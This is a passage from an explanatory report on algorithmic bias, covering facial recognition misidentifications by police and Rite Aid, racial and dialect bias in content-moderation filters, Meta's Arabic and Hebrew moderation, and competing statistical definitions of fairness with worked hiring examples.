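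Suppose every search carried the same risk of a wrongful arrest. If half the searches were for Black suspects, the chance that at least nine of the first ten people wrongfully arrested would be Black is about 1%. If four-fifths of the searches were for Black suspects, the chance would be about 38%. This calculation treats the ten cases as a random sample, but they are only the cases that lawyers and journalists discovered. Reporters who already suspect racial bias may be more likely to notice a Black victim, while poor defendants without good lawyers may be missing.

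Laboratory tests are therefore much better evidence than the arrests that some algorithms are biased. The arrests show how police treat a wrong result, which the tests cannot do. Dillon's case does not weaken the evidence of unequal error rates, because software that makes more mistakes with Black faces can still make some with white ones.

### False alerts at Rite Aid

Shops can act on a match within minutes, without a warrant or a prosecutor. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition recklessly in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The system compared customers with a watchlist of tens of thousands of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Many of the watchlist pictures were poor, and some came from employees' phones.

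When the software reported a match, employees might follow the customer, order them to leave or call the police. The FTC said the software had produced thousands of false matches. In one incident, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Over five days, the software produced more than 900 alerts for a single person on the watchlist, in more than 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Nobody could have visited all those stores in that time, so a simple check for impossible journeys would have revealed the fault.

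Rite Aid's use of facial recognition affected some areas more than others for two reasons. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. The technology was also more likely to produce false alerts at stores in mainly Black or Asian areas than at those in mainly white areas. The first disparity came from the company's choice of stores, so an unbiased algorithm would not have removed it. The second could reflect the software's errors, but worse cameras or watchlist photographs in those stores could also have contributed. The comparison was also between neighbourhoods rather than individual customers.

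Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, agreeing not to use facial recognition for security for five years. The FTC's main complaint was that the company had carelessly failed to test the system's accuracy, keep poor images off the watchlist, train its staff properly or track false alerts.

### The British threshold reversal

British police had a measurement of the bias and made a change to reduce it, then chose to reverse that change. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the episode in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces.

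In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review, commissioned by the Home Office, that the software for searching the Police National Database was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for suggesting matches. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

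According to the council's documents, the stricter threshold significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of facial recognition, replied that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that wrong matches waste police time.

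The two percentages do not show how many of the lost results were correct, so they do not show whether the police gave up useful leads. In the laboratory's later test on clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminated false positives and reduced correct matches only from 99.0% to 91.9%. If real searches gave similar results, about 15 in every 100 would have returned a correct match before the change, and 41 would have returned only innocent people. After the change, the 14 results left would all have been correct. But police often search with much worse pictures, so they probably lost more correct leads than this. The Home Office and the council have refused to say what threshold the police now use.

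The public did not hear about the bias until December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's results. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had learned of it only the week before. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing" given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police. Home Office tests in 2022, after an update to the algorithm, had already shown more false positives for women and differences between racial groups, along with a sevenfold increase in correct matches.

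The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm and that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. The *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* expressed confidence that existing training and procedures protected the public from the bias. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. This gives the Home Office's position some support, but the absence of reports depends on forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes, and nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match.

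### What the inspectors found

The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine these safeguards. The inspectorate reported on 11 November 2026, a week after the government announced new legislation in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026). The inspectorate's report covers searches of stored images by police forces and the National Crime Agency, and it undermines the confidence expressed in December 2025.

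Some investigators did not know that a face match was intelligence to follow up, not evidence, and some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on one. Bot Mutiny reports that in a small number of cases, officers relied on the result so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors warned that this could lead to wrongful arrests. They also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which leaves people at risk of a false match when they should no longer be in the gallery.

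Police did not always record their searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. Without a record, it may be impossible to tell why someone became a suspect, so the absence of reported wrongful arrests is less reassuring. The ICO's audits of five forces also found that compliance with data protection law was weaker for searches of stored images than for live cameras, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

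The inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74%, or about 216,000, returned at least one possible match. Few of these may produce a useful lead. In Scotland, only 81 of 4,006 searches, or 2%, led to a positive match, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. The Scottish total includes searches of a database of child abuse images, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, an officer should not assume that a possible match is probably right.

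The inspectors' findings do not show how often officers skip the necessary checks, because words such as "some" could mean a few investigators or many. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police chiefs, said the police remained committed to using it ethically and proportionately.

### Can human review correct the software?

Human review can catch errors, but people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, and the software gives them especially difficult comparisons. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists of candidates from a passport-screening system. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

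A reviewer who knows the software's answer also does not check it independently. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to judge how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw a decision, supposedly from a computer or another person, on whether the faces matched. These decisions changed how much similarity the volunteers required before calling a pair a match, but did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from different ones. A police officer who sees only faces the software has already selected may be similarly inclined to accept one.

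Even good reviewers can leave the racial disparity intact. If reviewers rejected nine in ten of the false candidates that the British police software returned at a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate would fall from 9.9% to 0.99% for Black women and from 0.1% to 0.01% for white women. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but the ratio between the two rates would be the same. To equalise the rates, reviewers would have to be much better at rejecting false matches for Black women than for white women. Research on memory for faces suggests that reviewers in a mostly white police force may instead be worse at it, because people tend to mistake strangers of another race for someone they have seen before more often than strangers of their own race.

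Police also sometimes skip the review. In New York, they omitted a required supervisor's check in about 8,700 of roughly 26,000 searches, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026).

Human review therefore does not always correct algorithmic bias. A second look at the face is a weak safeguard, because a person can mistake a lookalike for the suspect, just as the software can. Bank records cleared Lipps, and proof that he was elsewhere cleared Osorio. Police could have sought such evidence, which does not depend on anyone's appearance, before making either arrest.

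## Do moderation systems silence some groups more than others?

In tests, many moderation systems do. Filters for abusive posts have repeatedly flagged harmless posts that mention gay, Black, Jewish or Muslim people, or that are written in African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. The same filters miss a lot of abuse, including abuse aimed at some of these groups. Outsiders know much less about what social media companies remove in practice. An independent review concluded in 2022 that Meta's moderation had harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression. The evidence about Black users of Facebook and Instagram comes mainly from unnamed employees.

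### How a filter learns what counts as abuse

A toxicity filter estimates how likely people are to find a post abusive. Its developers train it on posts that human annotators have already labelled. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The annotators marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion.

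A site may delete or hide posts that score above its threshold, or send them to a human moderator. A false positive can silence someone who did nothing wrong, while a false negative leaves abuse online and its target unprotected.

A site can remove a group's harmless posts and also leave up abuse aimed at that group. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue that both errors occur because filters respond to the words in a message instead of what the message does. An adult's polite request that a child keep their chats secret may contain no suspicious words, while a greeting between two Black friends may contain a slur. Moving the threshold does not solve this, because raising it to keep harmless posts in African American English up also leaves up more of the abuse aimed at its speakers.

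### Words that name a group

Dixon and colleagues' original filter gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments they had collected but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If the whole collection had the same proportion, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was roughly

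0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

A program trained to minimize errors on such data can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. The data contained no such signal for "heterosexual", which was slightly rarer in toxic comments than in comments overall.

To correct this, the researchers retrained the filter with 4,620 additional harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They then tested it on invented sentences that combined identity words with friendly or hostile phrases. The chance that a toxic sentence scored higher than a harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0%, and the filter remained almost as good on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages instead lowered the figure to 94.6%, so the improvement came from the choice of examples, not the extra data.

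Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) reported in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that toxicity filters rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but "Some people are straight" as harmless.

The harm from a high score depends on how the site uses it. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" might appear sooner than others. If the site deletes high-scoring comments automatically, people will find it harder to discuss being gay.

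### African American English and the people who label it

Filters can also penalise people for their dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained filters on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They used a program to estimate whether each tweet was in African American English (AAE) or in English more typical of white Americans. In the first collection, the filter classified 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. In the second, it wrongly classified 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively.

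The 46% figure is much higher than one would expect on ordinary tweets. The tweets in that collection came from searches for terms in a database of hate speech, and annotators labelled 77% of them offensive, so the filter learned from unusually harsh material. On a separate set of tweets from people who had stated their race, the filter was 1.5 times as likely to call a tweet offensive if the author was African American.

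Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found similar gaps with filters trained on five collections. They compared 1.1 million tweets from people who mostly wrote in AAE with 14.5 million from people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. One filter classified 17.3% of the first group's tweets and 6.5% of the second's as offensive. A filter trained on another collection showed a much smaller gap for harassment, 3.2% compared with 2.3%. The only significant result in the other direction was for racism, where one filter labelled 0.1% of the first group's tweets and 0.3% of the second's as racist.

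Part of the bias comes from the annotators. Sap and colleagues asked workers on an online job site, three-quarters of them white, to judge whether 1,351 tweets could offend someone. One group saw only the text. A second group also saw which dialect the tweet was probably in, and a third was prompted to think about the author's likely race. The first group judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the second group and 30.1% for the third.

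This experiment shows that annotators' labels depend on what they know about the speaker. It does not prove that the lower figures are correct, because some annotators may have avoided labeling tweets offensive for fear of seeming prejudiced. But if annotators who see only the text do call too many AAE tweets offensive, the error rates above are probably too low, because the test tweets have the same biased labels.

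Annotators' ratings also vary with their beliefs. Sabadin and colleagues cite later research by Sap's team, in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English (AAE) as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on their labels would wrongly flag more posts written in AAE and miss more anti-Black abuse.

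Developers can now have language models do the labelling, but this has not removed the bias. *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that filters trained on labels from GPT-4 and Llama 3 had a higher false positive rate for AAE than for standard American English. Telling the models which dialect a tweet was in made them label more AAE tweets as hateful or offensive, although the same information makes human annotators label fewer.

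### Could the difference be in what people write?

A filter with the same error rates for every group should still flag more posts from a group that breaks the rules more often. Suppose two groups each write 1,000 posts, of which 100 in the first group and 50 in the second are abusive. If a filter catches 80% of the abusive posts and wrongly flags 2% of the others in both groups, it will flag 98 posts from the first group (80 + 18) and 59 from the second (40 + 19).

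The early studies of AAE could not fully rule out this explanation. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than another. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that one set of tweets might contain more abuse than the other. The program that identified the dialect also relied on word frequencies, and may have used some of the same words that the filters associated with abuse.

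A more recent comparison, in Ghimire's *How AI Fails* (2025), has the same difficulty. Ghimire ran 10,000 tweets in each dialect through toxic-bert, a freely available filter. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English. At least half of the AAE tweets scored about 0.05 or less, so a minority with high scores must have raised the average. Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless without checking them, so some of the high-scoring ones could have been abusive.

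Davidson and colleagues tried to narrow the possible explanations by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps shrank but did not disappear. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, for instance, one filter classified 7.4% of those from users of African American English (AAE) as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the others. Some gaps reversed among tweets containing a reclaimed form of the n-word. The filter that had shown the largest disparity overall classified 57.8% of these tweets from AAE users as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the others.

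Swearing explains a large part of the disparity. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) replaced the swear words and slurs in about 6,000 African American English (AAE) tweets with milder words of similar meaning. One filter then labelled 64% of the tweets offensive, down from 96%, and another labelled 5% hate speech, down from 28%. Tweets with features of AAE grammar, such as "he be working", received much the same labels as other AAE tweets. But the researchers did not rewrite those tweets in standard grammar, so they could not isolate the effect of grammar.

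The remaining 64% is still high for tweets without swear words. However, when the researchers checked 50 edited tweets by hand, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept the same meaning.

If a site forbids swearing, a filter that flags more posts in African American English may be applying the rule accurately, and the dispute is then about whether the rule is fair. A ban on words that one community uses casually and another uses mainly as insults is like a hiring requirement with a disparate impact, and the site would need a good reason for the ban.

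#### What matched texts can settle

Researchers can remove differences in content by writing the same message in two dialects. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English that online workers had translated into standard English. They asked three language models to rate both versions for 12 traits, including rudeness, aggression and intelligence, on a scale from 1 to 5.

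When the models saw one tweet at a time, all three rated the African American English versions worse on nearly every trait. Kondapally and colleagues measured each gap by dividing the average difference in ratings between the two versions by the standard deviation of those differences. The gap in ratings of how articulate a tweet was came to between 0.59 and 0.69, a moderate effect, but many of the other gaps were small. The gaps usually grew when the models saw both versions together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialects widened them further for two of the three models.

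A filter normally scores posts one at a time, so the smaller gaps are more relevant to removals. The side-by-side results matter more when a model ranks reported posts for moderators to review, or job applicants by their writing.

The two versions were supposed to mean the same thing, so a difference in content is a much weaker explanation here. Translation can still change the tone of a joke or make an insult milder, and the researchers relied on the translators to avoid this. Matched texts also cannot show how often a real site removes harmless posts by AAE speakers, which depends on what they write, the site's threshold and whether a person reviews the result. Kondapally and colleagues measured the models' assessments of tweets, not decisions to remove them. Their experiment is good evidence that dialect alone affects a language model's assessments, but it does not show that every gap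 in removals comes from bias.

### How commercial filters perform

Many websites buy or borrow a filter instead of building one. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five such services with about five million requests between March and August 2024. The table shows the services' errors on two collections of posts labelled by people. HateXplain contains short, mostly explicit posts, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains stereotypes and other indirect forms of hate.

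| Service | Harmless posts flagged, HateXplain | Hateful posts missed, HateXplain | Harmless posts flagged, SBIC | Hateful posts missed, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Perspective comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, but is separate from the Google service in the table. All five services flagged at least two-fifths of the harmless posts in HateXplain. Most missed hateful posts more often on SBIC, where such posts contain fewer obvious insults.

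These percentages do not predict how often the services would make errors on an ordinary website, because the collections contain many borderline posts and about half of each is hateful, whereas abuse is a small fraction of everyday conversation. The comparison between services is more informative because all five classified the same posts.

Hartmann and colleagues also compared how the services handled posts about different groups. In a partly computer-generated collection, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 posts about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it flagged at least 185 harmless ones. Most services often missed hate aimed at disabled people. These results cover posts about a group, which its members may not have written. But people often write about their own group, so a filter that penalises the word "Jewish" is likely to affect Jewish users most.

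In a stricter test, the researchers changed only the identity word in otherwise harmless sentences, for example by replacing the name of a majority group with that of a minority. This raised the hate score for most minorities, especially lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people, though words for Latino people usually scored lower than words for white people. OpenAI's service showed the least of this kind of bias overall, so improvement is possible, but it still missed more than half of the hateful posts in SBIC.

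#### Different verdicts on the same sentence

How a site treats a person also depends on which filter it uses. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems, including general language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested more than 1.3 million sentences, including friendly and neutral ones for comparison. The others combined the names of 125 groups with fixed hostile phrases and calls for harm.

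The moderation service of the French company Mistral gave hateful sentences an average score of 0.943, while Perspective gave them 0.514. The gap between these scores exaggerates the practical difference because the systems use different scales. Mistral's service flags a sentence at about 0.63, and OpenAI's at about 0.40. Comparing groups within one system avoids this problem. OpenAI's service gave hostile sentences about Christians an average score of 0.814 and the same sentences about "woke people" 0.417.

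That gap may reflect a deliberate policy, since many laws and site rules protect religion but not political opinion. Across the seven systems, hostile sentences about sexual orientation, race and gender also scored higher than those about education or social class. Disagreement between systems is harder to justify when it concerns a group that most rules protect. For hostile sentences about Asian people, the average score ranged from 0.627 with Perspective to 0.999 with Mistral's service.

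Most of the systems rarely flagged friendly sentences without slurs as hate. But all the sentences came from templates, so the results are weak evidence of how the systems handle sarcasm, slang or conversations between friends.

### Reclaimed slurs

Some groups use words among themselves that are insulting when outsiders use them. "Queer" is one example, and many Black Americans use a form of the n-word as a friendly term. A moderator who knows the speaker and the conversation can often tell an insult from a greeting, but a filter that analyzes only the text may not be able to.

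Suppose users post the same short greeting, containing the n-word, 1,000 times. In 900 cases one Black friend is writing to another, and in 100 cases someone is insulting a stranger. The filter has to give all 1,000 posts the same score, so no threshold can separate the friendly posts from the insults. Removing them all would silence 900 people who did nothing wrong, and keeping them would leave 100 insults online. Each post has a 10% chance of being an insult, so by the threshold rule *a*/(*a* + *b*), the site should remove them only if it thinks leaving up an insult is more than nine times as bad as removing a friendly post.

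The surrounding words often help show whether a slur is hateful, but filters have used them poorly. HateCheck, a set of test sentences that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, includes "We fought hard for queer rights" as well as hateful sentences containing the same word. According to Sabadin and colleagues, four systems correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, and two commercial services did worst. All four classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained enough examples of friendly swearing but not enough of friendly slurs.

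The same thing can happen with playful insults. Sabadin and colleagues also describe a study in which a toxicity filter scored the accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults to cope with hostility, and the filter scored them as real insults.

Newer systems can score the same sentence very differently. Fasching and Lelkes tested sentences that called all members of a group great people but named the group with a slur. When the slur was a racial slur for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave hate speech scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. Fasching and Lelkes treat these sentences as disguised hate speech, which is reasonable if the writer is outside the group, but a low score may be better if the writer belongs to it.

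Sites seldom know their users' race, so a filter usually cannot take it into account, and a rule that allowed a word to some races but not others would itself treat people differently by race. Race alone would not be enough to judge a post anyway. Davidson and colleagues ask what a site should do when a white user applies the word to a Black user, and how far the answer should depend on their relationship. An earlier team that included Davidson used a separate category for language that is offensive but not hateful, which would let a site penalize it more lightly. Critics replied that it is wrong to call the word offensive at all when so many AAE speakers use it innocently.

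### Arabic and Hebrew posts on Facebook and Instagram

Laboratory tests cannot show what happened to users of a real site, so the best evidence is an independent review of how Meta handled posts during the fighting between Israel and Palestinian groups in Gaza in May 2021. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, had asked for an investigation into whether Arabic and Hebrew moderation, including automated moderation, was biased, according to Meta's *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025* (2025). Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which interviewed staff and affected users and analysed data on Arabic and Hebrew cases, including decisions by people and by software.

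According to The Independent, BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have had an "adverse human rights impact" on Palestinian users, including on their freedom of expression and freedom from discrimination. Meta's software detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate than in Hebrew. That alone would not prove bias, since people might have been posting more violations in Arabic, but BSR found that one cause was Meta's use of a filter for hostile speech in Arabic and none in Hebrew. Lawfare notes that this contributed both to the removal of acceptable posts and to the failure to remove posts that broke the rules.

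Human moderation made things worse. The Intercept (2022) reported that Meta did not have enough Arabic- and Hebrew-speaking staff for the surge in posts, and may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. Each wrongful removal could also count as a strike against the user, and accumulated strikes made that person's other posts less visible.

In another case, a contractor's employee added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags because the name resembles that of the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, which is on a terrorism list. Al-Aqsa is also one of the holiest mosques in Islam. The block hid the hashtag from search results, according to the Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*. BSR found several instances of unintentional bias at Meta but no intentional bias.

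Meta (2022) replied that since May 2021 it had launched a Hebrew filter for hostile speech, and that it would continue to develop such filters. The filter should reduce the imbalance in detection, but it cannot by itself prevent mistaken removals of Arabic content.

Failing to detect abuse can have even worse consequences. Sabadin and colleagues cite a Facebook-commissioned assessment, which concluded that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's moderation systems failed to respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia.

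### Facebook's research on Black users

In July 2020 NBC News reported that Facebook researchers had found a racial gap in a system for disabling Instagram accounts. According to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*, two current employees and one former employee said the system was about 50% more likely to disable the accounts of users whose activity suggested they were Black than those of users who seemed to be white. They said managers had told them to stop the research and not to share it with colleagues.

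The figure came from a 2019 test of proposed rules. The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram's Algorithm Banned Black Users* reports that Instagram later adopted a modified version that its researchers were not allowed to test. Nobody outside the company therefore knows whether the final rules had the same effect. Facebook called the original method flawed, and a vice president, Alex Schultz, denied that the company had ignored research.

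A 50% difference in bans is large, but it measures how often the system acted, not how often it was wrong. As the example of the two groups shows, unequal rates of abuse could produce a gap of that size without unequal errors. The researchers also inferred race from people's activity on the site. Facebook could have investigated both problems by checking a sample of the disabled accounts, so its reported decision to halt the work is open to serious criticism even if the first estimate was wrong.

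In 2021, The Washington Post reported a related dispute over Facebook rules designed to ignore race. People familiar with the company said its attempts to be neutral came at the expense of minorities, according to IBW21's reprint of the article. After an internal project on the "worst of the worst" hate speech, executives adopted half-measures that left minority users more likely to see racist posts. A policy executive had warned in a document of a possible backlash from "conservative partners", according to an excerpt on Election Law Blog.

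The document is stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts. It shows that executives considered the political risk, but doesn't establish that this decided the outcome. Identical rules may protect groups unequally if some receive far more abuse, but stricter rules for attacks on those groups would treat similar posts differently.

In November 2021 Meta said it was examining whether its platforms treated users differently by race (MPR News, *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently*, 2021). Some Black users had complained that the company removed their posts about racism as hate speech. These complaints fit the laboratory findings on identity words, but they cannot show how often such posts were wrongly removed.

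### Moderation since 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would focus its automated filters on illegal content and serious violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. For less serious violations, it would generally wait for a user to report a post before acting. Software should therefore remove fewer harmless posts that nobody has reported. But people who receive abuse have to report more of it themselves, and the decisions that follow a report can still be biased.

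Developers have built language models specifically for moderation, called guard models, some of which cover more than 100 languages. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for an online-safety company, tested two guard models and three other freely available systems in 11 languages. The test sentences came in hateful and harmless versions that looked alike, so a system could tell them apart only by their meaning. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker.

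The more capable systems were better in nine of the languages, but they remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. These gains therefore widened the gap between the best- and worst-served languages. Sabadin and colleagues also found that a system can appear fairest in a language it handles badly if auditors count only false positives. A filter that recognises almost nothing in a language may flag very few posts, so it seldom removes a harmless one but leaves nearly all the abuse online.

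## What do the competing definitions of fairness require?

Most definitions of fairness require some rate to be the same in every group, but they differ in which rate. It may be the share of people who get a yes, the share of errors, or the share of yeses that are correct. Two other definitions compare individuals instead of groups. A system can satisfy one definition and badly fail another.

### One shortlist, two complaints

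Suppose an employer uses a tool to shortlist applicants from two groups of 1,000 people each. Group A has 500 qualified applicants and group B has 200. In both groups, the tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 50 of 500 | 80 of 800 |
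| Total selected | 450 | 240 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |

The employer could call this fair because the tool selects qualified applicants at the same rate in both groups, and likewise for unqualified applicants. Members of group B could reply that the tool selects them about half as often as members of group A (the impact ratio is 24/45, or 0.53).

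Members of group A could complain too. A third of the people selected from group B are unqualified, compared with a ninth of those selected from group A, which looks like a lower standard for group B. Rejections also tend to be less accurate for group A. Of the 550 people the tool rejected from group A, 100 (18%) were qualified, compared with 40 (5%) of the 760 it rejected from group B. All of these figures are correct, and each complaint matches a different definition of fairness.

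### Equal selection rates

Demographic parity answers group B's complaint. If *G* is a person's group and *Ŷ* is the system's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), it requires

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = B)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the formula requires the probability of a yes to be the same for both groups. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018), the psychologist Richard Darlington described a version of this definition in 1971. The definition does not depend on anyone's judgement of who is qualified, which is an advantage if those judgements are prejudiced. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes it as well suited to jobs and university places, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required.

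*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to demographic parity. The first is that a perfectly accurate tool would fail the test, because it would select 500 people from group A and 200 from group B. Raising group B's selection rate to 45% would mean choosing 450 of its members, at least 250 of them unqualified. The second is that demographic parity allows an employer to choose carefully from one group and carelessly from the other. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the best ones. If those candidates then do badly, their results may seem to justify discrimination later.

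Equal totals can also hide unequal treatment. Ferrara points out that a model might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the two biases cancel out.

Robert Thorndike, who worked on educational testing, proposed in 1971 that each group should receive yeses in proportion to its number of qualified people. In the example, group A gets 450 yeses for 500 qualified applicants, a ratio of 0.9, and group B gets 240 for 200, a ratio of 1.2. By Thorndike's measure, the tool favours group B.

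### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as an alternative to demographic parity. If *Y* is the true answer (1 for qualified, 0 for unqualified), the definition requires

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B), for *y* = 1 and *y* = 0

The formula requires equal true positive rates across groups when *y* = 1 and equal false positive rates when *y* = 0. The tool in the example satisfies both conditions. Equal opportunity, a weaker definition from the same paper, requires only the first. It addresses the complaint that a tool overlooks qualified applicants from one group more often than those from others.

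A perfect tool always satisfies equalized odds. If a tool makes errors, equalized odds limits its overall performance to what it achieves for the group it serves worst, so the employer has a reason to collect better data about that group. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker.

Equal opportunity makes sense when people want to be selected, as in hiring. In a police facial recognition search, the false positive rate matters more to innocent people. At a threshold of 0.80, the Cognitec software violated equalized odds because its false positive rate was far higher for Black people than for white people.

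The main weakness of both definitions is that they assume the recorded answers are correct. If only 200 members of group B count as qualified because managers underrated the others, a tool can have equal error rates and still reproduce the managers' prejudice. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, researchers analyzed data from an experiment on age discrimination in hiring. Some models seemed unbiased by the usual measures, but a disparity of 10 percentage points remained after the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data.

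### A yes that means the same in every group

Predictive parity answers one of group A's complaints, that a yes is less reliable for group B. It requires equal positive predictive values:

P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = B)

Equal opportunity is based on the share of qualified people the tool selects, and predictive parity on the share of selected people who are qualified.

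Calibration within groups applies the same idea to scores. If *R* is the score, it requires

P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *G* = B) = *r*

One definition of fairness requires, for example, that 70% of the people with a score of 70% be qualified in each group. Otherwise an employer would have to know an applicant's group to interpret the score. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) made this condition central to the debate about whether the definitions are compatible.

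Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity, as Chouldechova explains. Suppose an employer selects everyone who scores above 50%, and this gives 400 people from each group, all with calibrated scores of either 60% or 90%. In one group, 100 people score 60% and 300 score 90%, so 330 of the 400 are qualified. In the other group, 300 score 60% and 100 score 90%, so 270 are qualified. The positive predictive values are therefore 82.5% and 67.5%, even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

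It therefore matters whether a definition applies to the scores or to the decisions. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* shows this with an invented example, and the hiring tool can serve as another. Suppose the tool gave everyone it selected a score of 88.9% in group A and 66.7% in group B, and everyone it rejected a score of 18.2% in group A and 5.3% in group B. These scores would be calibrated within both groups. A threshold of 50% would produce the same decisions as before, with equal error rates, but predictive parity would still fail.

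### Independence, separation and sufficiency

*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, sorts the group definitions into three families. In the table, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and *R* can be a score or a yes-or-no answer.

| Family | Condition | Meaning | Definitions |
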